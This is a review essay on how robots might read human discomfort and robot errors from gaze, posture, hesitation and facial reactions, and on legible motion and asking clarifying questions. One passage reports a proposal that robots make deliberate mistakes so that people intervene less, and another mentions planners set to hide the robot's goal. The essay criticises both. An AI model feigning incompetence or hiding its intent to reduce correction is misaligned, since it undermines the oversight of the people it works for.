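There are several reasons to give that score little weight. The researchers counted ratings of 8 and above as comfortable. Average ratings fell only from 8.3 at 2 m to 7.6 at half a metre, so the cut-off lay between these averages, and a rating just under 8 counted as "not comfortable". The tree also recognised comfort more accurately than discomfort, though a robot meant to notice unease needs to be good at recognising discomfort. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a set of 76 recordings in which 49 belonged to the class that the F1 describes. On such a set, a program that always predicted that class would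 have scored 0.78 without using any gaze data.

The study follows an earlier one, SensPS, in which ten people talked with a human experimenter at distances over the same range. According to *SensHRPS*, eye data predicted comfort in that earlier study better than heart rate or skin conductance did, and the best model, a Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), reached an F1 of 0.87. With Ameca, the Transformer scored only 0.57, and the best model was the decision tree, which had scored 0.54 between humans. *SensHRPS* suggests that simple thresholds carry over better to a larger and more varied group. But the two studies also used different cutoffs for discomfort, with SensPS counting any rating below a perfect 10 as uncomfortable, and with ten people in one study and 19 in the other, chance could explain much of the change in the models' ranking. The comparison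 is therefore weak evidence that robots and humans make people uncomfortable in different ways.

In *Eye-tracking support for analyzing human factors in human-robot collaboration*, Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues studied long, repetitive assembly work and found that pupil dilation was a good indicator of the effort of learning the task, while pupil diameter was a good indicator of mental fatigue. A new worker's pupils could therefore change from hour to hour even if the robot never bothers him.

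### Industrial robots that adapt to the operator

Factories are a good place to test such signals because the lighting is steady and the worker stays near the machine. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that slowed down when people came close. It had four speeds, from 30% to 100% of the maximum for the task, and changed its path to avoid anyone within 40 cm. Sixteen people assembled small Lego models next to it and handed them over, once with the adaptive version and once with one that did not adapt to them. Fifteen said the adaptive robot made them more comfortable, and ratings of mental workload were 13% lower with it.

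Distance alone controlled this robot, although *SensHRPS* cites it as one triggered by pupil size. The researchers recorded pupil size only to find out whether later robots could use it, and the results were mixed. Pupils were smaller when people were further from the robot, and they were smaller with the adaptive version in the two seconds after a very close encounter. Over the whole session, though, the adaptive version made no reliable difference to pupil size, and people's workload ratings didn't predict it. Almost everyone described an improvement with the adaptive version, which a robot using pupil size to assess its own behaviour could have missed.

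It is also unclear what people liked about the adaptive robot. It moved about a third more slowly on average than the other version, and the study did not include a robot that was always slow for comparison. Three participants mentioned the other version's louder or more threatening noise. One felt safer because the researchers' explanation of the adaptive functions beforehand had shown that the programmer had thought about safety. Three of those who preferred the adaptive robot said they would probably choose the faster one if they had demanding targets to meet.

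*Dynamic velocity scaling for industrial collaborative robots* (Manzardo, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose speed changes from moment to moment with the operator's visual attention and whose path changes more slowly with the operator's mental workload. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload* that the workload estimate comes from pupil dilation. In a test of the robot with 26 people, productivity improved by 18%, workload by 5% and acceptance by 9%, and the response to gaze contributed to all three gains. So a robot can respond to people without slowing a factory by a third. However, attention and workload are not the same as discomfort. A worker who watches the arm may be interested in it, or afraid that it will hit him.

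### Posture and face

An ordinary video camera can capture posture and facial movement well enough to measure them. Some software marks the shoulders, elbows and other points of the body in each frame, and other software scores facial action units, which are coded movements of single muscle groups, such as a lowered brow. In *Comfortability Recognition from Visual Non-verbal Cues*, Lechuga Redondo, Sciutti and colleagues (2022) applied both kinds to recordings of 26 of iCub's interviews. They cut the videos into nearly 8,500 three-second clips, watched them without sound and rated the guest's comfortability in each. They then used software to describe each clip with 118 numbers, mainly averages and measures of variation for the face, upper body, gaze and head.

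The best program was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly classified 75% of the clips by whether the guest was uncomfortable. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since the researchers had rated 49% of the clips as uncomfortable. Upper-body position alone gave 74% accuracy, compared with 70% for facial action units and 67% for gaze. This suggests that the face added little information beyond upper-body position.

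In that test, the program had been trained on other clips of the same people. When the researchers tested it on each guest after training it only on the other 25, average accuracy dropped to 57%, ranging from 27% to 81% for individual guests. Part of the original 75% may have come from recognising the guest and the stage of the interview, because the position of someone's shoulders in the picture can indicate who they are as well as how they feel. For the hospital corridor, 57% is the relevant figure. A home robot might get closer to 75% with its owner, but only after somebody had labelled a lot of the owner's behaviour, and those labels would still record what an observer saw.

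Combinations of gestures may be more informative than any single gesture. *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust* (Lee, Knox and colleagues, 2013) describes experiments in which pairs of strangers chatted for five minutes and then played a game with money. Each player had four tokens, worth $1 each if kept and $2 each to the partner if given away, so giving tokens meant trusting the partner to do the same. People gave fewer tokens if they had more often leaned back, touched their face, touched their hands and crossed their arms. None of the four gestures predicted much on its own. A model that used all four, and later the order in which they occurred, was better than the players themselves at predicting how many tokens someone would give.

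The woman's lean would therefore give the tea robot stronger evidence of discomfort if she also folded her arms and rubbed her hands. But the game measured trust between two people, and a person can trust a robot and still dislike having a tray near their chin. People also make some of these gestures when they are thinking hard. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier system for assembly workers that used self-touching to help estimate mental effort and stress. They left self-touching out of their own system because they consider it untypical of work with a robot.

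Lee and colleagues show why context matters with the example of an eye-roll, which looks like contempt in isolation but like humour when it comes with a large grin. Vision-language models, which take in images and text together, are obvious candidates for reading expressions in context. Instead of choosing 118 measurements in advance, a developer can give the model the whole scene and a description of what the robot was doing, so that it can take account of a hot cup near someone's face. The model should still have to pass the same tests as the older classifiers, on people it has never seen and against what those people say they felt, because a fluent explanation of why the woman looks tense isn't evidence that she is tense. Another useful test would be to keep the video the same and change only the description of the robot's action. If the verdict changes every time, the model may be inferring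 discomfort from the tray and making little use of the woman's behaviour.

### Hesitation

People near a robot sometimes stop moving halfway through a task, or start to reach for something and pull back. A camera that tracks their hands can detect this. Xiong and colleagues had ten people assemble a gearbox with parts that a robot arm delivered. They count a moment as hesitation if the hand is moving more slowly than a set speed during an unfinished joint step between the person and the robot. The score is the total length of these moments divided by the total time spent on joint steps. If a joint step lasts 20 seconds and the hand is below the set speed for five of them, the score is 0.25.

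This rule excludes someone who has finished and is resting, but it can't distinguish a worried person from one waiting for the next part. The researchers interpret the pauses as a sign of mental workload and make no claim about discomfort. In one example, the worker's skin conductance and muscle activity changed during two detected pauses, but both also changed at other times.

Pausing and discomfort can have different causes. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023), 40 people with no experience of robots screwed nuts on to bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. They rated their comfort after each of 12 rounds, and the researchers marked on video every time someone stopped when they could have carried on. Comfort depended on how far the robot's working area overlapped with the person's, while pausing depended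 on the robot's speed and the shape of its path. In the early rounds, people paused longest when the arm moved slowly along a path designed to reveal its target. The researchers suspect that this confused people, who stopped to work out where the arm was going. Pauses became shorter with practice, and most of the later ones were probably people waiting for the robot to finish.

A reach that bends away from the robot seems to reflect discomfort more directly than a pause does, but the evidence is modest. In *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues had 21 people repeatedly slide a stylus across a table while a robot arm swept a padded stick back and forth near their path. Their reaches bent away by an average of 41 mm when the robot repeated exactly the same movement and 60 mm when its movements varied most, even though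 the varying robot kept further away on average. The researchers conclude that uncertainty about the robot's movements causes the discomfort.

However, the correlation between the size of the bend and the anxiety people reported was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Reported anxiety didn't differ significantly between the robot's movement patterns, and muscle activity and pulse showed no clear trend. The participants also had instructions not to bump into the robot, and people would leave more room around an unpredictable obstacle whether or not it made them uneasy.

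Hesitation can also be a courtesy. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which is about teaching robots to hesitate in ways people understand, notes that people use hesitation to negotiate who goes first or to soften a commitment. It describes earlier work that found a characteristic pattern of hand acceleration when two people reached for the same thing. A robot might use that pattern to recognise someone giving way. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that most methods for making robots express uncertainty seldom separate curiosity, fear, giving up, and being torn between approaching and withdrawing. A robot that reads human hesitation has to make the same distinctions, and it can't make them from hand speed alone.

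Other information can narrow down why a worker hesitates. If she pauses while looking at the instructions, she is probably thinking about the task. If her hand pulls back just as the robot's arm starts to move, she is more likely to be reacting to the robot. If she keeps her hand still and watches the arm, she could be nervous, working out where it will go, or politely waiting. The robot can draw back a little to check whether it is the cause. If she resumes at once, the robot was probably in her way, although she may not have been afraid of it. If she stays still, the difficulty may be with the bolt.

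Slowing down is less certain to help, although it is the most obvious response to a hesitant person. If Howell and colleagues are right about why people paused, a slower robot arm could prolong the hesitation because people would have to wait longer to see where it is going.

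## Moving so that people can see what the robot will do

People react to what they think a robot is about to do, and they may be wrong. Suppose the home robot is taking the tea to a side table just past the woman's shoulder. If it first moves toward her face, she may lean back because she mistakenly expects a collision. If the robot treats her lean as an objection to the side table, it will wrongly change its destination. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If she thinks the robot is heading for the table when it is about to put a hot cup in her lap, she will sit still, but her calm isn't evidence that she wants the cup there.

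Designers can therefore make reactions more useful without improving the detector at all, by changing how the robot moves.

### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish legible motion from predictable motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal from it. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

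Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible and predictable motion to two kinds of handwriting. People write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend would expect to find there. Legibility and predictability also conflict when a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together. Reaching straight for the right-hand bottle is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be going for either. Swinging out to the right first makes the goal clear sooner, but it looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal. With only one bottle on the table, the straight reach is both predictable and legible.

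Legibility and predictability both affect what a flinch means. If the robot's motion is illegible, people may react to a goal it doesn't have. If the motion is unpredictable, it may itself cause the unease, as Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues concluded from people's wider reaches around an erratic robot arm.

### How an observer infers the goal

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of what an observer will infer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects the robot to be efficient. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and she considers a path exponentially less likely as its cost rises. She then compares how well each possible goal explains the movement so far. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability she gives to goal G is

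P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp[V(S, G) − V(Q, G)]

Here P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was before the robot moved, and V(X, G) is the minimum cost of a path from X to G. The expression in square brackets is the progress the robot has made towards G. The cost of the path already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The formula is an approximation, because an exact one would have to add up every path the robot might still take.

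Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with goal A at (−0.2, 1) and goal B at (0.2, 1), in metres. The observer thinks the two goals are equally likely, and the cost of a path is ten times its length. The robot is going to B. The table compares a straight path with one that bends outwards through (0.3, 0.5).

| | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Point reached about halfway | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.5) |
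| Distance saved towards A | 0.437 m | 0.313 m |
| Distance saved towards B | 0.510 m | 0.510 m |
| Probability of B at that point | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Length of the whole path | 1.02 m | 1.09 m |
| Legibility score | 0.62 | 0.72 |

On the straight path, the probability of B is exp(5.10) ÷ [exp(5.10) + exp(4.37)], or about 0.68. The detour brings the hand no closer to B at this point but takes it further from A, so B becomes a much better explanation than A. However, the detour makes the path about 7% longer.

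The legibility score in the last row averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement and gives more weight to the early part:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so it falls steadily to zero. The scores in the table assume this weight and a constant speed. A planner can start from the straight path and repeatedly bend it in whatever direction raises the score. This calculation produces exaggeration, a standard technique in animation, without anyone programming it in.

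The result depends heavily on the factor of ten, which represents how strongly the observer expects efficiency. If the distance in metres were not multiplied by ten, the probability of B would be only 0.52 on the straight path and 0.55 on the detour. A robot has no obvious way to determine which factor suits the woman in the armchair.

### When exaggeration stops helping

With two goals, each further swing away from the wrong goal raises the score, even when the path has become absurd. An observer might then decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore sets a maximum cost for the path, which keeps it within a "trust region". In tests with novices, optimising for legibility helped within this region, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's intention. Too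 much exaggeration could therefore cause the unease that the robot was trying to interpret.

Some scenes leave a robot little room to exaggerate its motion. If the goal is the middle object of three, swinging to either side suggests one of its neighbours, so the straight path is the most legible. A legible path can also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect.

In the 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa report an online experiment in which 432 people watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and scored higher for being right sooner. Their scores averaged 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. Others imagined the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight reach matched better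 for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach and got five different explanations. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. To be predictable, a robot may have to learn what each person expects of it.

Mathematical scores are only a rough guide to how well people can tell what a robot will do. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) tested ten scores against the guesses of 640 people who watched parts of eight movements by a real robot arm. Most scores correlated with how often people guessed the goal correctly at a strength of around 0.5, but some of these correlations were negative because the scores penalised long paths. The clear exception was a score that used people's guesses in its calculation,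 which takes too many resources for everyday planning.

In a second test, people's guesses depended on their viewing angle, which most of the scores ignored. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa propose planning the robot's movements around what an observer can see from her position. Their score matched people's guesses in the second test less well than several scores that ignored the angle, but the test used only two movements. Viewing angle still matters for someone in an armchair, who may find it hard to judge how far away a robot's hand is when it comes straight towards her.

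Clutter makes it harder to infer a robot's goal from its movement. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch Baxter robots reach for one of five neatly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The robot stopped partway, and people ranked the objects it might be reaching for. With both legible planners, their first guesses were further from the right object in the crowded scene. The study's new planner, which steers the hand away from other objects as if they repelled it, did better than the older one in clutter but no better with five objects. Even with the new planner, people were often unsure after the first part of a movement. Many asked for smoother or straighter motion, and some were confused by the sudden stops, which were part of the experiment. A coffee table with cups, glasses and a remote control is probably more like the crowded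 scene than the tidy one.

### Planners that adjust legibility

Because legible motion takes longer and can look strange, a robot should use it only where it helps. Recent planners control how legible a path is with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a usable path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the paths changed smoothly as the researchers adjusted the setting, and at 1 the planner matched an existing one built only for legibility.

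*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot choose between legible and efficient motion. The robot draws an imaginary ellipse around the route to its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, it moves legibly, and otherwise it takes an efficient path. The table gives the paper's simulation results for a robot arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how far the path stays from the other block, especially early on, and efficiency measures how short the path is. Higher scores are better for both.

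| Planner | Separation, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, ambiguous scenes | Efficiency, clear scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion planner | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Always legible | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Legible only when needed | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The adaptive planner gives up some clarity in ambiguous scenes but avoids most of the drawbacks of constant exaggeration. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran it on a real arm, where planning a movement took about five seconds. That is too slow to change course when someone flinches, so the robot would need a faster way to stop.

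Neither team has yet tested whether people understand these movements better. Distance from the wrong block is a convenient substitute for legibility, but Wallkotter and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it. The lower half of the dial makes the robot's movements ambiguous, which Shi and colleagues mention could be useful against an adversary. But a robot that hides its goal from the woman in the armchair leaves her less time to object.

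### Legibility and people's corrections

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legible motion changes how people correct a robot. At Yale, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm onto a different course at any time, and they believed it was learning from them, but it was following a script. Half of the participants had a competent robot, scripted to succeed in 75% of its attempts, and the others had an incompetent one, scripted to succeed in 25%. The arm moved legibly, predictably or illegibly, which made six groups of ten people. In the illegible condition, it set off towards holes it was not going to use. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour and half on the workbench near the right hole.

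People corrected the competent robot sooner and for smaller deviations. When the motion was legible, they first pushed the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path left, and the incompetent robot after 14.8 seconds, with 4% left. Predictable motion gave similar results. The researchers had expected people to trust a competent robot for longer. They suggest that people instead hold it to a higher standard, and give an incompetent robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

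The paper also reports that people failed to correct the incompetent robot in 11% of the cases where it was about to fail, compared with 3% for the competent robot. They needlessly corrected the competent robot in 10% of the cases where it was about to succeed, compared with 2% for the incompetent robot.

However, these rates do not fit the paper's count of corrections. The incompetent robot was going to fail in 1,440 attempts and succeed in 480. The reported rates would produce about 1,290 corrections, but the appendix lists 1,411. The numbers fit much better if the labels on the paper's measures are switched. The 11% and 3% would then be the shares of uncorrected attempts that were going to fail. People would have missed about 4% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7% of the competent robot's, which would reverse the main finding. They would also have needlessly corrected both robots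 at about the same rate, in roughly 6% of the attempts that were going to succeed.

The difference matters for learning from silence. Wang and colleagues advise against reading too much approval into a lack of correction when the robot is competent. If the labels are reversed, silence is a worse sign with the incompetent robot, because more of its attempts fail. This is the base-rate problem again, and it would arise even if people were equally attentive to both robots.

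Legibility had no significant effect on how well people distinguished coming failures from successes, whichever way the labels should go. With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Exaggerating the motion was also unlikely to help much when the arm was heading for a bare patch of bench right next to the correct hole. Still, this is the most direct test here of whether legibility improves correction.

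Legible motion may even have made the force of a push a less useful cue. With the incompetent robot, people who pushed harder tended to correct slightly more precisely when its motion was predictable (a correlation of 0.18), but not when it was legible (0.01). A robot that treated a hard push as a sign of a precise correction would often be wrong.

The researchers suggest that robots might occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes so that people make fewer needless corrections. This is hard to reconcile with corrigibility, because the robot would be pretending to be incompetent so that people intervene less.

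Pushing the arm is also an explicit command, and people may flinch at things they would not bother to correct. The study is therefore better evidence about deliberate supervision than about involuntary reactions.

### Legibility and comfort

A person who understands where a robot is going might also feel more at ease, but the evidence is mixed. In the nuts-and-bolts experiment by Howell and colleagues, the robot arm took blocks from either inside or outside the area where the person's hands were working. It moved at an average speed of about 10 or 19 centimetres per second, and either went straight to each block or, in the legible version, first lined up with the block's column on the table. People were much more comfortable when the robot mostly stayed out of that area, and their comfort fell less often from one round to the next. Neither the higher speed nor the legible path had a significant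 effect.

These results may not apply to faster or less reliable robots, since even the higher speed was modest and the arm never failed or suddenly changed its behaviour. Each combination of overlap, speed and path had only five participants, all students. It is also doubtful that they found the legible path legible. The researchers chose it because they thought lining up with a column would reveal the target, but at low speed it made people pause longest.

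Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports a more favourable result from another task that people did with a physical robot. Predictable and legible motion improved performance, made the collaboration more fluent and raised ratings of qualities such as trust or comfort. The benefit may depend on whether people need to know the robot's goal to do their own part. For a robot that works beside someone, keeping its arm out of that person's way seems a better first step than making its path more expressive.

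### What a flinch or a silence is worth

The earlier example shows how much legibility could add in principle. Suppose A is a cup the woman is still drinking from, and B is an empty one the robot has come to collect. She always wants to keep A, and on one visit in ten she also wants to keep B. She flinches whenever she thinks the robot is reaching for something she wants to keep, and she misreads its goal as often as the model implies.

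When the robot was halfway along the straight path to B, she would mistake its movement for a reach towards A 32% of the time. She would flinch on about 39% of visits, but she would really want to keep B on only 26% of those visits. On the detour, she would flinch on about 21% of visits, and 48% of those flinches would be real objections. Her silence would also be more informative. If the robot reached for her own cup by mistake, she would fail to react about 29% of the time on a straight path but only about 11% of the time if it swung out the other way.

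These gains assume a hypothetical supervisor who watches the whole movement and always reacts, and the Yale experiment provides no evidence that real supervisors benefit as much. Legible movement can't help if she isn't watching, so the robot should give little weight to her lack of reaction unless it has reason to think she was looking. Even if she was, she may have kept still out of politeness. A flinch is also ambiguous, because she may have understood the robot's goal but disliked its speed.

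A robot could still use the observer model to interpret a reaction. It would estimate what the woman thought it was doing just before she flinched, and treat the flinch as evidence about that goal. If the model gave B a probability of 0.55 at that moment, the robot should first make its intention clearer. If the probability were 0.95, the robot would have better reason to think she objects to losing the empty cup.

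Sometimes a robot can't make its intention clear by changing its path. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of an assistive arm whose movement does not reveal whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. They recommend that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its motion leaves its intention unclear. If the woman leans back while the cup could still be headed for her hand or the table, the robot can learn more by asking where she wants it than by taking a wider curve.

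## Turning a reaction into a pause, a question or a stop

A robot that detects a flinch has little time to decide whether to carry on, ask or stop. How readily it should act depends on how often its detector is right. Much of the evidence comes from programs that use people's facial reactions to detect robot errors. Errors differ from discomfort, but they are easier to study because researchers can plan them and know exactly when they happened.

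### Detecting errors from faces

In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) asked 54 people to watch 46 short videos at home while their webcams filmed them. Forty of the videos showed a person or a robot failing at something, and six showed a task going well. The researchers then trained a small neural network, BADNet, to judge from a single frame whether the viewer was reacting to a failure. They made three versions, each using a different method of labelling the frames.

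When the same people appeared in the training and test data, precision was between 90% and 96%. With people who were not in the training data, two of the versions did no better than chance and the third averaged 64%, based on only four people. Webcam video has about 30 frames a second, so a test frame can look almost identical to a training frame, and the 90% to 96% figures probably reflect some memorising.

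ERR@HRI, a series of competitions for programs that detect errors in human–robot interaction, has produced similarly modest results on new people. The first competition, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used data from 23 employees who had talked with a robot wellbeing coach at work over four weeks. Two coders marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the user seemed awkward, meaning confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. Of the two labels, awkwardness is closer to discomfort. Competitors received measurements of the face, body and voice, and had to predict the labels for five people who were not in the training data.

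Macro F1, one of the scores that decided the ranking, is the average of the F1 for moments with a problem and the F1 for moments without one. The table compares the organisers' baseline with two of the three entries: Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024), *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*, and Pramanick and Rossi (2024), *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024*. The second row gives the calculated score of a program that never raises an alarm.

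| | Robot mistake | User awkwardness | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test time | 17% | 23% | 34% |
| Never raising an alarm | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Janssens and colleagues, highest of three models | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Pramanick and Rossi | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Pramanick and Rossi came third, with scores barely above those of a program that never flags anything. That program would also roughly match their 82% accuracy on robot mistakes. Macro F1 can mislead too. During development, one model that Janssens and colleagues tried reached a macro F1 of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.09 on mistakes. Giving mistakes more weight in training lowered accuracy to 45% and raised the F1 on mistakes to 0.30, compared with about 0.28 for a program that always flags a mistake.

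The winning entry, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, relied heavily on data about who spoke when, and it performed worse with posture data. Interruptions and failures to answer count as mistakes in this dataset, so a record of who was speaking can reveal some mistakes directly, which makes the result weaker evidence that a program can read people's reactions. Both teams that entered a second competition in 2025, the *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, beat its baseline.

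The third, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), gave competitors raw video instead of ready-made measurements. One task used 1,645 clips of 45 people from the Bystander Affect Detection dataset. This time the imbalance ran the other way, with 87% of the clips showing someone watching a failure. The organisers' baseline, a version of BADNet, had a macro F1 of 0.502 on nine new people. Its published scores are consistent with labelling 39 of the 43 clips in which nothing went wrong as reactions to a failure, so a robot that apologised whenever it detected a failure this way would do so almost all the time.

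The other main task tested whether a face can reveal trouble before it happens, which would be more useful for preventing harm. Twenty-nine people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Programs had to infer each person's prediction from about two seconds of video of their face. The baseline's AUC was 0.564. AUC is the chance that a program gives a random clip of someone expecting trouble a higher score than a random clip of someone expecting success, so guessing gives 0.5. Three teams beat a baseline in at least one task, but the organisers' paper does not give their scores.

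As the iCub interviews suggested, detectors do much better when they have been trained on the person they monitor. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports that the best type of model, trained separately for each of 26 people, detected errors with an average accuracy of 93.5%. For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues filmed faces from below with two infrared cameras on a neckband. Their detector outperformed ones that used ordinary video, and it also generalised especially well to new data from the same person. A home robot's owner might agree to wear a neckband for a while, but a hospital visitor probably wouldn't.

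Remembering a person's earlier encounters may help a detector read people it wasn't trained on. *REPAIR-Bench* (Pioldi, Batra and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people fetching items from a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds a hospital's emergency supplies. The failure detector received only facial and head movements. On people outside the training data, its F1 was 0.80 when it could use the person's earlier trials and 0.68 when it couldn't. Its median error in timing the failure was about three seconds.

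These are the best results here for new people, but the study's design probably helped. Each person had five trials, exactly one of them free of errors, so a model that retained information from earlier trials could predict failure in every trial after the error-free one. The researchers also appear to have used data from the held-out people to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate scores. The robot failed in about four out of five trials, much more often than a useful robot would.

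### A detector that asks

*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, Johns Hopkins University, 2022) describes a detector that used only facial action units. Twenty-three people believed they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, and the arm dropped one. A small neural network classified the person's expression three times a second. Because a single twitch could cause a misclassification, the software added up the results over a sliding window of 3.67 seconds and raised an alarm only if the total was high enough.

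People began to react an average of half a second after the drop, but the alarm came after 3.25 seconds. A robot approaching at 0.4 metres per second, the speed Gao and colleagues used, would cover 1.3 metres in that time. A detector like this is too slow to prevent a collision, so the robot also needs sensors that stop it when someone is in the way.

The detector raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per trial, all caused by people reacting to something else the robot had done. For example, they reacted when it put an object down correctly, or showed relief when it worked after an earlier error. The detector failed with the two people who didn't visibly react to the drop, and gave two false alarms per trial with the two who reacted to nearly everything. Covering the face with a hand and then taking it away could also trigger the detector.

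Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, put a similar detector inside a working robot. Two cameras record the user's face and a microphone records speech, and either source can signal a possible error. The software flags a possible error from the face if it has classified more than half of the last four seconds as a reaction to an error. The language model GPT-4 sorts each utterance into a request, a report of an error, an answer to the robot, a reaction or something irrelevant. A remark such as "you missed it" counts as a reaction because it suggests a problem without clearly reporting one.

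If the robot was moving when the person reacted, or had moved in the three seconds before, it pauses and then asks a yes-or-no question about the task, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" Otherwise it ignores the reaction. The researchers never had it ask directly whether it had made an error, because they didn't want people to think it was error-prone.

If the user says that something is wrong, the robot apologises and starts a preprogrammed recovery routine. If the user says that all is well, the robot carries on and raises the threshold for facial reactions, so it needs stronger evidence before it interrupts again. The threshold then gradually returns to its original level. Users can also report an error at any time in their own words.

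To test the system, the researchers had 28 people build a bench out of pipes with the robot and then direct it as it packed objects into boxes. The robot made planned errors, such as picking up the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. Half of the participants used the full system, and the others used a version that relied on them to report errors.

| | Assembly, full system | Assembly, reports only | Packing, full system | Packing, reports only |
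|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay, all errors | 8.98 s | 11.22 s | 4.78 s | 6.74 s |
| Delay when the user reported it | 9.77 s | 11.22 s | 4.04 s | 6.74 s |
| Delay when the robot noticed a reaction | 7.70 s | – | 5.44 s | – |
| Share found through a reaction | 38.5% | – | 53.8% | – |
| Errors detected | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |

The full system was about two seconds faster in both tasks. Participants also rated its error handling in the assembly task higher, at a median of 6.25 out of 7 versus 5 for the other version. The packing results are also encouraging because the facial detector, though trained only on assembly work, still caught most of the errors found through reactions.

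The source of the two-second advantage is less clear. In the packing task, the robot's own detections were slower on average than users' reports, so the advantage came from people reporting errors sooner than they did with the other version. In the assembly task, faster reports account for about two-thirds of the advantage. The researchers think people spoke up earlier because they were working with an attentive robot. Another possibility is that the robot asked before the slowest reporters spoke up, which removed them from the average for user reports. One participant hadn't planned to report an error but did so when the robot asked. Removing slow reporters this way wouldn't affect the overall averages, but those come from only 14 people per group, and the analysis treats several robot errors with the same person as independent.

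The perfect detection rates cover only errors that participants noticed and described afterwards. They also include errors that people reported without prompting, so the facial detector alone didn't find 100% of the errors.

### Why asking helps

The question made a noisy detector usable. A robot that acts directly on a facial reaction needs to be right most of the time, but one that uses the reaction only to decide when to ask can tolerate many false alarms, as long as it catches enough of the real problems. The user's answer then shows which alarms were real. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one.

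The movement check can't do this alone. It removes reactions to a phone call or a passer-by if the robot has been still for a while. But the false alarms in the 2022 study were all reactions to things the robot had done, and most of those would pass the check. The check can also discard reactions to real errors. Stiber and colleagues found that people at the university coffee robot took almost 19 seconds on average to react to an error, so many of their reactions could have come after the robot had stopped moving.

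An answer is also more informative than a frown. Participants who were asked about the task often volunteered what had gone wrong, and one explained that an object belonged in the food box. If the robot had seen only the frown, it might have moved further away.

The study doesn't report how many of the robot's questions were needless, so it can't show how many needless questions people will tolerate. Participants generally liked the questions. Some thought the robot asked only when it was unsure, which made it seem more aware than it was. But the whole session lasted about 50 minutes, and people might like the same question much less after hearing it 200 times.

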